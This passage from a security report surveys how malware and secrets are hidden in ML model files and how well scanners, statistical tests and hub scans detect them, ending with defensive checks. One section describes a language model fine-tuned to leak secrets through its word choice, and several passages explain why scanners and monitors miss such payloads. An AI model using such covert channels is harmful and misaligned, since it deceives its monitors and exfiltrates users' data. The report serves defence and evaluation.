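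The method divides all the tokens the model can write into two groups, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. Suppose "large" is in the first group and "big" is in the second. To send a 1, the model writes "big", a choice most readers would not question. A reply of 32 tokens carries 32 bits, or four characters of text. The attacker, who knows the groups, finds the text in public and recovers the bits.

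Westphal and colleagues taught a model this by having its original version write replies using only tokens from the required group at each step, then fine-tuning the model on those replies. They mixed in mathematics and ordinary instructions so that it would keep its other abilities. The table shows five models after further training meant to hide the secret from detectors that examine a model's internal activity. The researchers tested them on prompts and secrets that were not in the training data.

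| Model | Bits correct | All four characters correct | Average change on six benchmarks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 99.1% | 79.2% | −8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.8% | 72.7% | −5.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 98.7% | 70.1% | −2.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 98.6% | 68.3% | −1.6 |
| Phi-4 14B | 98.2% | 58.2% | −1.3 |

Among the five models, those that leaked data better also lost more of their ability. Five models are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because a model that must choose each token from half the vocabulary cannot always choose the best one. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Ministral dropped from 78.6% to 59.5%, which anyone comparing it with the original would notice. Phi-4 lost only 0.6 points, too little to detect with the test's 1,319 questions. A buyer who noticed Ministral's decline would be more likely to blame poor fine-tuning than data theft.

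These benchmarks measure whether the leak damages the model's other work, but they don't test for the leak itself. They score replies as right or wrong, and choosing "big" over "large" doesn't change the score. In principle, a functional test could look for odd patterns in word choice, but Westphal and colleagues say the shift in a leaking model's text can stay within the range that ordinary fine-tuning produces.

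The secret is in the model's visible outputs, and the attacker sees the same text as anyone else who reads or monitors them. The weights in the file differ from the original model's, as expected after fine-tuning. The network carries only text that the bank meant to publish.

However, the channel carries little data and is easily disrupted. A 16-character password would take four replies. At Qwen3 8B's success rate, all four would arrive intact only about 24% of the time, unless the password came up often enough for the attacker to compare copies. The attacker gets nothing from text that stays inside the bank. The attacker needs the model's exact words in their original order because each bit depends on its position, so an editor who adds one word to the opening sentence shifts every bit after it.

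## How well scanners and statistical tests find payloads

A payload that doesn't change a model's answers may still leave traces in the file. Antivirus engines check for the bytes of known malware, and serialisation scanners check for dangerous instructions in pickle and similar formats. Researchers have also tried using steganalysis, the statistical detection of hidden data, on the weights. Only steganalysis can find a payload that lies inert in the weights, and its main published tests used image networks with 32-bit weights.

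### Antivirus engines

Antivirus engines rely heavily on signatures, which are byte patterns taken from known malware. To test *EvilModel*, Wang and colleagues used VirusTotal, a website that runs an uploaded file through dozens of engines. They first uploaded eight malware samples in plain form, and between 50% and 94% of the engines flagged each one. They then uploaded some of their infected models, and none of the 58 engines flagged any.

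Hitaj and colleagues ran a similar test of MaleficNet on MetaDefender, which they describe as a set of 32 engines. For comparison, they hid the malware with OpenStego, a program that hides data in images. The table shows the share of engines that flagged each sample.

| Malware | Plain file | Hidden with OpenStego | Hidden with MaleficNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeus-Dec | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| Stuxnet | 89% | 0% | 0% |
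| Destover | 84% | 14% | 0% |
| Bladabindi | 76% | 10% | 0% |
| Asprox | 73% | 8% | 0% |
| Kovter | 62% | 5% | 0% |

The exact percentages for plain files are all multiples of 1/37, so those scans probably used 37 engines rather than 32. That difference is far too small to explain the contrast.

Encoding defeats signatures because a signature matches only if the same bytes appear in the same order. EvilModel puts three bytes of malware in each weight, with a non-malware byte between each group of three, which breaks up any longer pattern. MaleficNet spreads each bit as a faint signal across many weights, so it stores no malware bytes. A scanner would have to repeat the extractor's sorting and decoding to read a payload stored in the order of the neurons. Wood and Stringer know of no general-purpose scanner that can do this.

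An antivirus company could add an extractor for each published method, but extracting a MaleficNet payload also requires the attacker's secret seed. The attacker's extractor on the victim's machine needs the same seed, so an analyst who finds that extractor can probably recover the malware.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of either test with current engines. Newer evidence from payloads that should be easier to find gives little reason to expect better detection. Düzgün reports that antivirus engines do not detect the compressed trojan in the second Mir2k file, although it is stored in one piece after the weights. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) lists four malicious pickle files, of which VirusTotal flagged one, based on a detection by a single engine out of 77.

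### Scanners for dangerous instructions

A pickle scanner reads a file's instructions without carrying them out and checks which functions they would call. It can use a denylist, flagging any file that uses a function known to be dangerous, or an allowlist, flagging any file that uses a function not known to be safe.

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Art of Hide and Seek* why neither a denylist nor an allowlist works well for every model. Python's libraries contain so many functions that can run code that a denylist is bound to miss some. Each machine learning library needs different functions and keeps adding more, so an allowlist will inevitably leave out harmless ones. Hugging Face's own scanner combines both lists and leaves the user to judge any function on neither, which most users don't know enough about security to do.

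*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) compares seven tools on 84 models labelled malicious and 252 clean ones. The models came from the developers of PickleBall, which builds a separate allowlist for each machine learning library.

| Tool | How it works | Malicious models caught (of 84) | Clean models flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | Allowlists | 84 | 51 |
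| ModelAudit | Denylist and other rules | 82 | 91 |
| PickleScan | Denylist | 79 | 16 |
| ModelScan | Denylist | 75 | 16 |
| Fickling | Analysis of pickle instructions | 2 | 252 |
| DynaHug | Runs the model and looks for unusual activity | 84 | 252 |
| ModelShield | Runs the model and looks for harmful activity | 47 | 0 |

Two of these results are weak evidence of how well the tools work in general. Fickling could not read PyTorch's archive format. DynaHug, whose baseline for normal activity came from text-generation models, flagged every file in the collection, including the clean ones.

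ModelShield, Ali and Case's own tool, loads and runs each model in a separate process, records the requests that process makes to the operating system, and works out which ones the model caused. It raises an alarm only for a harmful sequence, such as reading a private key and then sending data to an outside address. This is why it raised no false alarms but missed 37 files. In 23 of the missed files, the code ran but did nothing that ModelShield counts as harmful, and 16 of those only printed a message. Nine others needed Windows or software that was missing, four were broken, and one contained no malicious code.

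Ali and Case then used ModelShield on 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026. It found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. ModelScan caught 29% of them, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. PickleScan had caught 94% in the older collection, so a scanner's detection rate on known samples is a poor predictor of its rate on new uploads.

These percentages cover only the malicious files that ModelShield found, so they don't account for any it missed. To look for missed files, Ali and Case ran the other scanners on 10,000 of the models and inspected every file that any of them flagged. Eight of those files were malicious, and ModelShield had caught only five of them.

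Most of the 41 models were probably tests by researchers or hobbyists, since Ali and Case describe only two as real-world malware. One of those two was the Qwen2 impostor with the reverse shell, and none of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it.

Other studies have deliberately looked for weaknesses. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu and colleagues found large gaps in four widely used scanners and reported them to the developers. Pradhan and colleagues found gaps in ten scanners, in the checks of four model hubs and in PyTorch's restricted loader.

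A pickle scanner cannot detect malware in the weights, but it may detect load-time code that extracts it. A tool that runs the model has a better chance, because it can detect the malware wherever the file stored it, provided the payload starts during the test. Ali and Case acknowledge that a payload may stay dormant if it needs a particular input, a delay or a different operating system. If the extractor arrives separately, as it must with a safetensors file, neither kind of tool will find anything in the model.

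### Statistical traces in the weights

One way to look for hidden data is to compare a suspect model's weights with a clean model's. Hitaj and colleagues tried this with ten networks that shared the same design, training method and data. They hid Stuxnet in one and compared every pair with the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. This test calculates the share of each model's weights that falls below each possible value, then finds the largest difference between the two models' shares.

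Every pair of models differed significantly, even when both were clean. Training involves random choices, including the starting weights, so no two runs end with exactly the same distribution. Fine-tuned models also differed from their originals. A significant difference therefore does not show that either model contains a payload.

The size of the networks makes this almost inevitable. If each model has *n* weights, the KS test reports a difference at the 5% level once the gap exceeds about

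1.36 × √(2/*n*)

For the 23.5 million weights of a ResNet50, the threshold is 0.0004. The test would detect a difference if 50% of one model's weights were negative and 50.04% of the other's.

Hitaj and colleagues conclude that nobody can detect a MaleficNet model by comparing its weight distribution with that of a clean counterpart. This is true if the counterpart comes from another training run, but a comparison with the exact model the attacker started from would reveal the changes directly.

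They also looked for the signal itself. Adding up many random pluses and minuses of equal size gives a binomial distribution, so they checked whether the infected model's weights followed one. The weights did not, but this doesn't show that the payload leaves no trace. The signal is so faint compared with the original weights that the weights as a whole would not look binomial even with a payload present.

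#### Model X-Ray

Detectors can also learn from examples to recognize infected weights. In *Steganalysis of AI Models LSB Attacks*, Gilkarov and Dubin (2023) trained detectors to find payloads in the low-order bits. The detectors were nearly perfect when the payload reached the higher fraction bits but did poorly when it used only the lowest bits. The networks they examined had only about 2,000 weights each, and training the detectors took about 40,000 such networks.

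In *Model X-Ray*, Gilkarov and Dubin (2024) reduced the training set to six models by turning the problem into image recognition. They split each 32-bit weight into its four bytes and treated each byte as a grey pixel from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The first bytes of all the weights formed one picture, the second bytes another, and so on. They placed the four pictures side by side in a single image and shrank it to a fixed size. The lowest-order bits therefore got as much space as the sign and exponent.

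A small neural network then learns to convert each image into a list of numbers, so that clean models have similar lists and infected models have similar lists. The detector classifies a new file by checking which group its list is closer to.

In the main experiment, the team trained detectors on three small image classifiers, each in a clean and an infected version. They then tested the detectors on five other small architectures and on a set of larger ones with 10 to 100 million weights. The table gives the accuracy of the better detectors when training and test files had the same number of overwritten bits. Random guessing would score 50%.

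| Bits overwritten in each weight | Small networks | Larger networks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55–65% | not stated |
| 3 | about 60% | not stated |
| 4 | about 70% | not stated |
| 5 | about 80% | not stated |
| 6 to 15 | 100% | 70% or more |
| 16 or more | 100% | 100% |

This is a strong result for architectures the detector had never seen. Overwriting 16 bits barely affected the accuracy of most classifiers in the earlier experiments, so Model X-Ray can catch payloads that a functional test would miss.

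The evidence behind these percentages is weaker than it appears. The small-network figures come from repeated training runs, but the test set had only five clean files. A detector that correctly passes all five could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence. The payloads were also conspicuous, because the team repeated the same malware until it filled every weight. An encrypted payload has no such repetition, and the last bits of an ordinary 32-bit weight already look nearly random, so a detector might have much less to find.

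Gilkarov and Dubin also tested the detectors on MaleficNet payloads, which the detectors had not seen in training. The best detector listed scored 80%. The test set had three clean models and 13 infected ones, so calling every file infected would have been right 81% of the time. The 80% may be an average that weights the clean and infected groups equally. That would make it better than guessing, but half of the score would then depend on three clean files. The team also used the MaleficNet results to decide which detectors to list, which tends to inflate the best score. The experiment suggests that spread-spectrum payloads leave some trace, but doesn't show that anyone can reliably find it.

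Gilkarov and Dubin say the main limit of their work is that it is restricted to 32-bit image networks. They suggest that a picture made from the last byte of each weight might be enough for a 16-bit format. Language models could also be difficult because of their size. A model with eight billion 32-bit weights takes up 32 billion bytes, so if the method shrank it to 256 × 256 pixels, each pixel would represent almost half a million bytes. A payload of a few megabytes might then affect very little of the picture.

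#### Later work

Foundjem and colleagues report that payloads in the last 16 fraction bits of four transformers remain "stealthy". They measured how far the weights had moved from the originals, and the largest overall change was 0.07%. This is consistent with Model X-Ray's perfect score at 16 bits, because Model X-Ray examines the pattern of the bits. Changing the low-order bits hardly affects the total distance, however unusual their pattern.

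Backdoor detectors can't replace steganalysis, because they can miss data hidden in a model's weights. Rahaman and colleagues tested BAIT, a backdoor detector that examines a model's behaviour, on models with training settings hidden in their weights, and it classified the models as benign.

Results are more promising for a different problem, detecting models trained to leak secrets through their choice of words. Westphal and colleagues use a small program called a probe to test whether a model's internal activity reveals the secret more clearly than the original model's does. One version of the probe missed the altered Qwen3 14B and another missed the altered Llama 3.1 8B, but together they flagged all the models in that comparison. The method needs the original model as a baseline, and it detects a learned habit rather than a stored program, so the result does not carry over to malware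 in the weights.

### Scans of whole hubs

Several teams have searched Hugging Face for malicious models on a large scale. For *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) collected data on all 555,755 model repositories in March 2024 and examined the 4,023 with the most downloads. They looked for models that did something dangerous when loaded, such as opening a network connection or running a command. According to Foundjem and colleagues, Casey's team confirmed 14 malicious files by hand.

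Casey and colleagues say their sample is large enough for a 2% margin of error. That calculation applies to random samples, but theirs contained only the most popular repositories, and most malicious uploads presumably attract few downloads before someone removes them. They also monitored models only during loading, so they would have missed anything that starts when a model receives an input.

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) covered far more of Hugging Face in *Models Are Codes*. For over three months, their tool monitored a copy of the site at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. It extracted code from pickle files, from a Keras format that can contain functions, and from the scripts that load datasets. It then traced how data moved through that code and compared it with known malicious patterns. The tool found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, and nine malicious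 scripts among 176,000 datasets.

Zhao and colleagues rated GGUF and safetensors as not vulnerable to code injection and focused on other formats. A search based on that rating would have skipped files like Mir2k's, where the user starts the program.

Düzgün's scan of 26 November 2026 covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, all with GGUF files. The scan used gguf-radar, which checks chat templates and looks for bytes outside the tensors without running anything. The count excludes repositories that Hugging Face had already removed.

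The three hub-wide searches of 2024 and 2026 found malicious models at very different rates. Ali and Case found about one per 2,600 recent uploads to Hugging Face, Zhao and colleagues one per 7,700 models, and Düzgün one per 655,000 repositories. Much of the difference must come from what each search looked for. Düzgün's five cases were all GGUF files, whereas most of Ali and Case's were pickle or PyTorch files, many of them apparently harmless experiments.

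None of these searches tested the weights for hidden data, so a safetensors file with malware in its low-order bits would have passed every one of them. This weakens the argument that attackers do not use the technique because no real case is on record. The searches do provide some indirect evidence about self-extracting pickles, which have to contain code that starts the recovered program. Searches of load-time code had a fair chance of detecting that code. The searches provide almost no evidence about payloads whose extractor is outside the model file.

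### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a hub has 226,310 repositories with GGUF files and, as in Düzgün's scan, five are malicious. A detector catches all five but also flags 1% of clean repositories. That makes about 2,263 false alarms, and the chance that a flagged repository is malicious is

5 / (5 + 2,263) ≈ 0.22%

or about one in 450. The detector's perfect record on malicious files makes no difference to the 2,263 false alarms, which come from the clean ones. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the level Westphal and colleagues used to set their probe's threshold, there would be about 11,300.

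For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only five of 226,305 clean repositories, or about one in 45,000. Demonstrating that rate would take roughly 136,000 clean test files with no false alarms. Model X-Ray's main test had five clean files. ModelShield had no false alarms on 252 clean files, but its true false-alarm rate could still be 1.2%, which would be too high.

Actual scans have had this problem. When Ali and Case ran the other scanners on 10,000 models, the tools flagged 565 between them, and 557 were harmless. Only one alarm in 71 was real, even though malicious models were much more common in that sample than in the GGUF example. Ali and Case also report that 84% of the models flagged in Casey and colleagues' study were false alarms. With 14 confirmed cases, that implies around 88 alarms, few enough to check by hand.

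Requiring two detectors to flag a model can reduce false alarms. If the second also had a 1% false-alarm rate and its errors were unrelated to the first's, only about 23 of the 2,263 false alarms would remain alongside the five real cases. But detectors that work alike make the same mistakes. ModelScan and PickleScan flagged the same 16 clean models in Ali and Case's comparison, so requiring both to flag a model would have removed none of those false alarms. A tool that runs the model is more likely to make different errors from one that reads the file, but it takes longer. ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model. At Ali and Case's estimate of 4,856 models a day, one copy would need almost two years to check all the repositories in Düzgün's scan.

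An alarm is more likely to be correct when there is already reason to suspect the file. If one in 100 files from one kind of uploader were malicious, about half the alarms from a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would be correct. False alarms are also less of a problem when a check finds something that can be confirmed. Anyone can confirm that a GGUF file contains a Windows program after its last tensor, whereas a statistical test of the weights gives only a degree of suspicion.

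## What to check besides output quality

An evaluator who clears a downloaded model for use because it did well on a benchmark relies on an argument like this:

1. The model scores as well as expected.
2. A model that someone had tampered with would score worse.
3. Therefore the file is safe to load.

A benchmark can show that a model performs well, but not that its file is free of malware. Many of the attacks described so far hide a payload in unread bytes, in the last bits of the weights or in the order of the neurons, which may change the score by less than the test can detect, or not at all. Even if malware always lowered the score noticeably, a good score would not rule it out, because a publisher can put malware in a model's first release, and then there is no clean version to compare it with. The evaluator also has to load the file to get the score, and malware that runs on loading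 may already have run by then.

A good score does show that the file contains a working model. This rules out crude fakes such as the Qwen2 impostor, which had no real weights. Suppose that one in 1,000 files from a certain kind of uploader is malicious, and that half of the malicious ones contain no working model. After a good score, the chance that a file is malicious is

0.0005 / (0.0005 + 0.999) ≈ 0.0005

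or about one in 2,000. If the other malicious files score as well as clean ones, extra questions will not reduce that chance any further.

*Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, joint guidance from security agencies in eight countries, including New Zealand's NCSC and the US National Security Agency (NSA), warns that malware hidden in a model's weights or metadata could run while the model performs as expected (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025). It recommends performance tests for finding harmful changes to a model's behaviour and gradual losses of accuracy, rather than hidden malware.

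### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash shows whether a file is the one the publisher released. SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint. If the download's hash matches the publisher's, nobody altered the file on the way. But if the hash is on the same web page as the file, an attacker who can replace the file can usually replace the hash too.

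A digital signature is harder to replace, because a forger would need the publisher's private key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The publisher's software hashes each file in the model, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer, and signs the list of hashes. The signature goes in a separate file, so the model does not change. The user's software checks the signature with the publisher's public key and compares the hashes of the downloaded files with the signed list. The check fails if one character in a listed file has changed.

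A valid signature means little unless the user knows who should have signed the model, because the format accepts self-signed certificates, which anyone can make. The signing tool introduced in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore has the user enter the identity they expect and the service that vouches for it. If Mir2k had signed its files, the valid signatures would have shown that the files came from Mir2k, but not that they were safe. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) points out a similar limit to the verified badges on Hugging Face, which confirm an organisation's identity but are not security audits.

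New Zealand's NCSC notes that these methods cannot reveal changes made before publication. They may still help if an attacker hijacks a trusted publisher's account, as in one of Siddiq and colleagues' scenarios. An attacker who has the account but not the signing key cannot sign the altered model. But Sigstore also lets publishers sign by logging in to an identity service instead of keeping a key, and anyone who steals that login can sign the model.

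OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that two model hubs, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle, have integrated the format. HiddenLayer, which helped develop it, says more cautiously that they are adopting it. Hugging Face has advised users to rely on signed commits, which show who made each change to a repository.

Users can also pin a version, which means telling the software to download only that version, but many do not. Siddiq and colleagues counted 3,803 code-checker warnings about unsafe downloads in code from Hugging Face repositories, a category that covers downloads with no pinned version.

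### Formats that hold only data

The joint guidance recommends formats that hold only weights and cannot run code, and finds that they rarely have significant drawbacks. But *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month still contained pickle files in March 2025. About 21% had no other format.

PyTorch's restricted loader cannot open all of these files. Of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories, 219 (15.4%) had a model that the loader could not open, and users downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in one month. The maintainers of flair, a text-processing library, turned off the restriction so that their models would open. Flair users may therefore lack this protection even with an up-to-date PyTorch.

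Many repositories contain both a safetensors copy and an older pickle copy, so a policy of using safetensors should specify which file to download as well as which format to prefer.

A model format can look like plain data and still let a file run code. Some formats describe a complete model in structured text. Keras, for example, has a "safe mode" that is supposed to block dangerous objects when it rebuilds a model from such a description. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six previously unknown flaws in mechanisms of this kind, including some in Keras's safe mode. Each flaw allowed a crafted file to run code. The paper's survey also found that reassuring labels like "safe mode" strongly influence how safe users feel.

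Safetensors avoids this problem because it stores numbers and labels, not instructions for rebuilding a complete model. The code for the architecture has to come from somewhere else, ideally a standard library the user already trusts.

### Bytes that nothing explains

A strict parser accounts for every byte in a file. Düzgün gives the rule for GGUF:

end of model data = start of the data section + end of the farthest tensor

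Apart from a little padding, nothing should come after that point. A strict parser can also check for gaps between tensors and reject padding that contains anything other than zeros. It doesn't need a clean copy of the model or a list of known malware, and compressing or encrypting the payload does not help the attacker. Düzgün's gguf-radar can also write a new file with the same weights but without the extra bytes.

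The rule is harder to apply to PyTorch files, since an ordinary save can include values that the model does not use. Metadata can also be hard to judge, because a licence field several megabytes long may follow the format's rules, but someone should still look at it. Data hidden in the weights always passes this check, because every byte belongs to a declared tensor.

### Templates and custom code

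Models in safetensors and PyTorch formats usually keep their chat template in a separate file, so avoiding GGUF does not remove the risk of a malicious template. A reviewer should read the template in the downloaded copy and compare it with the original developer's. If the differences have no clear purpose, the simplest solution is to use the original developer's template.

Custom code takes more work to review. Siddiq and colleagues found it in 36,697 of 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories (1.74%). An organisation that refused all custom code would therefore rule out few models, though some important ones, such as DeepSeek-R1, would be among them.

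An organisation that allows custom code needs someone to read it, because automatic tools offer limited help. Siddiq and colleagues found that 67,009 of 128,487 Python files from five hubs could run during loading. PickleScan and three other scanners reported nothing in that code, mainly because they are built to examine model files.

General code checkers gave many warnings, mostly about poor coding habits. On Hugging Face, 78% of one checker's findings were about "assert", a common debugging statement. Another tool, YARA, compares files with known patterns, including those of malware. It flagged 2,562 repositories, but 83% of its matches were for a pattern that identifies a 3D drawing format.

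### Isolation and monitoring

The model should first be loaded on a machine where malware can do little harm, such as a disposable virtual machine with no network connection, no passwords or access keys, and no write access to anything valuable. A payload that tries to download more malware will fail, and one that tries to steal data will have nothing to take and nowhere to send it. But isolation does not remove the payload, so malware that does nothing during the test will still be in the file when the model goes into service.

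Users usually have to isolate a model's custom code themselves when they load it. Siddiq and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, none of the five hubs they studied fully isolated this code during loading. Kaggle, which was not one of the five, relies mainly on isolating the cloud notebooks in which people run models, according to Digregorio and colleagues.

New Zealand's NCSC advises organisations to quarantine outside datasets on isolated systems and to give software only the permissions it needs. Both precautions also make sense for downloaded models. They can be inconvenient, since models with custom code often fail on managed platforms that restrict it. Some benchmark leaderboards also forbid custom code.

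While the model is isolated, the evaluator can record the operations its process requests from the operating system, which a benchmark score does not measure. A program that serves a language model needs to read its own files, use memory and the graphics processor, and answer requests. It does not need to open a browser's password store or start PowerShell. Even with the network cut off, failed attempts to connect can still appear in the log.

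A payload can stay dormant during testing, so monitoring should continue after deployment. Blocking every unapproved outgoing connection is useful at that stage.

### Sanitisation before use

Sanitisation can destroy a payload in the weights even if no one has detected it. New Zealand's NCSC suggests pruning, compression or fine-tuning, and warns that these often reduce the model's performance. They disrupt simple payloads, but some laboratory payloads with error correction have survived all three. Reordering the neurons and token lists has been more effective and barely affects the model's answers. None of these methods removes malicious scripts or templates.

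Sanitisation changes the file's hash, so the publisher's signature no longer matches. An organisation should therefore check the signature before it sanitises the model, and then sign the new version with its own key. It can also compare the original and sanitised copies with the sensitive paired test to check that the model still works as well as before.

### Four hard cases

The table shows how each check copes with four difficult situations.

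| Check | Compromised publisher signs the file | Data hidden in safetensors weights | Payload waits for an update | File converted after the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash or signature | Misses it | Misses data present at signing | Pinned hash reveals a changed file; a new signature may be valid | No longer matches |
| Data-only format | Stops load-time code in the weight file | Data stays, but cannot run by itself | Does not stop new scripts or templates | Depends on the new format |
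| Strict parsing | Finds extra bytes | Misses it | Finds a program already waiting in unread bytes | Needs repeating |
| Review of templates and code | May find the malicious part | Finds only an extractor | Needs repeating for each version | Needs repeating, as the template may have changed |
| Isolated loading | Limits the damage | Nothing runs | Helps only if the new version is isolated too | Should cover the conversion |
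| Monitoring | Finds a payload that acts during the test | Nothing to see | Must continue after the update | Should cover the conversion |
| Sanitisation | Affects only payloads in the weights | Can destroy the data | Can destroy a payload in the weights before the extractor arrives | Needs repeating if an outsider did the conversion |

An update that starts a payload can come from someone other than the model's publisher. A new version of some other software could contain an extractor, and a pinned hash would not reveal it because the model file stays the same. Siddiq and colleagues also describe an attacker who alters the model stored on the user's own disk, so software should check the hash every time it loads the model, not only after the download.

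Conversion gives the file a new hash, so the earlier checks no longer cover it. A user can repeat the conversion from the original with the same software and settings. If the result has the same hash, the person who supplied the converted file added nothing of their own. The joint guidance recommends a similar practice called reproducible builds, in which developers publish a product's components and instructions so that users can build it themselves and compare hashes. Many users could repeat a conversion even if they couldn't repeat the training of a large model.

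A payload in the weights may survive the conversion, since Tan and colleagues report recovering their payload intact after quantisation. Conversion can also damage an uninfected model. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that developers worry about this, and it recommends checking performance afterwards, a task well suited to functional tests.

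### Official advice and actual practice

Much of the official advice is about keeping records. The joint guidance recommends a registry of model versions that the organisation has verified, tested and approved, and a bill of materials, which lists the components of an AI system. CSO Online's *CISA's AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory* (2026) reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its G7 partners have published minimum contents for such lists, though these are not mandatory. If someone else finds that a model is malicious, an organisation can use its list to see which of its systems use that model, but the list cannot reveal a hidden payload. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) looks at how signatures could protect such records from tampering.

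For technical detail, the joint guidance refers readers to three catalogues of attacks and risks, from the US standards institute NIST, the research organisation MITRE (ATLAS) and the software security group OWASP. The guidance places malicious serialisation and malware hidden in weights under the same NIST category. Earlier advice from the NSA (2025), CISA, the FBI and other agencies deals mainly with securing data used in AI systems.

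The joint guidance also suggests using model scanners, but warns that their effectiveness can be hard to verify. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* states that the hub scans every file whenever a repository changes. A file without a badge may not have been scanned yet, or its scan may have failed, so a missing warning does not show that the file is clean.

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) took 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security company's database had flagged as unsafe and found 3,757 of them named in code across 5,040 GitHub repositories. They then searched 1,156 Python files for recurring patterns in how developers used these models. None of the patterns included a check of the model's origin or any sanitisation. Some developers had explicitly allowed custom code or switched off PyTorch's restricted loader.

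This finding is worrying, but it does not show how careful developers are in general, because projects that still use flagged models are probably less careful than most. The method searches for common patterns in the code around a model's name, so it could miss an unusual check or one that a company runs before the model reaches its programmers. Not every reference puts someone at risk, either, since the model that appeared most often was one of Hugging Face's own test models.

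### How much effort should go into the weights?

One view is that hiding malware in weights is mainly a concern in the laboratory, and that defenders should concentrate on code and metadata. The recorded attacks support this view. Blocking code also helps against malware hidden in weights, because that malware needs code to extract it, and blocking makes that code harder to deliver.

The opposing view is that malware hidden in the weights will matter more as easier hiding places disappear. The Safetensors format, for example, leaves no room for extra bytes, and Hugging Face is working with PyTorch's developers so that PyTorch may use it to save models. Wood and Stringer also point to smartphone app stores, where similar hidden malware has already evaded detection.

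Malware hidden in a model's weights still needs code to extract it, so the technique probably suits only the few attackers who can get harmless-looking extraction code onto a machine but cannot easily bring in the malware itself.

Defenders should deal with every model's code and metadata first. Sanitising the weights as well makes sense where a break-in would be serious, and it doesn't have to take long. Foundjem and colleagues' method took a fraction of a second, though on models far smaller than current language models. Sanitising the weights matters more when a model leaves a sealed environment, because a thief who receives it can use their own computer to extract data hidden in the weights.

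### A worked evaluation

Suppose that on 25 November 2026 a company wants to use Mir2k's "uncensored" version of Qwen3.5-9B. The trojan is already in the file, but the chat template is still clean.

1. The company checks the source. The account is new, nearly all its repositories are empty, and there is no signature from a publisher that the company trusts. It records the file's hash and treats the file as untrusted. Checking the source would also have exposed the Privacy Filter impostor, because its repository did not belong to OpenAI.

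2. The company downloads only the GGUF file and leaves out any pickles and scripts. This does not exclude the trojan, but it would have kept out the Qwen2 impostor's reverse shell and the Privacy Filter script.

3. A strict parser checks the file's length. In round figures, suppose the data section starts at byte 6,000,000 and the farthest tensor ends 5,300,000,000 bytes later. The file should then be about 5,306 million bytes long, but it has 5,318 million. The extra 12 million bytes contain the trojan and its filler. The company should reject the file at this point, but the remaining steps show what the other checks would have found.

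4. A reviewer reads the template and finds nothing wrong. In a copy downloaded after the next day's update, the reviewer would have found the instruction to begin every answer with a PowerShell command. Reading the template would also have exposed the trigger phrase in timdedid's models.

5. The company loads the model in isolation and monitors it. Nothing suspicious happens, because the trojan needs a person to start it. A self-extracting pickle or an attack on a flaw in the loader could have shown up here if it acted during the test.

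6. The company sanitises the model. Removing the extra bytes gets rid of the trojan, and reordering the neurons and token lists could also destroy a payload in the weights that the earlier steps would have missed. Reordering is awkward in a four-bit GGUF file, where neighbouring weights share a scale. With a model it had reason to trust, the company would do better to get the 16-bit version, reorder that and convert it to GGUF itself.

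7. The company runs its benchmark, and the model scores as expected. It would have scored the same before step 6, with the trojan still in the file. The benchmark could have caught a fake with no working weights or serious damage from the sanitisation.

8. If the company had approved a model by this process, it would add the final file's hash to its registry, check the hash at every load and block unapproved outgoing connections. When Mir2k replaced the template on 26 November, the company's copy would have stayed the same. Anyone who wanted the new version would have had to start again at step 1.
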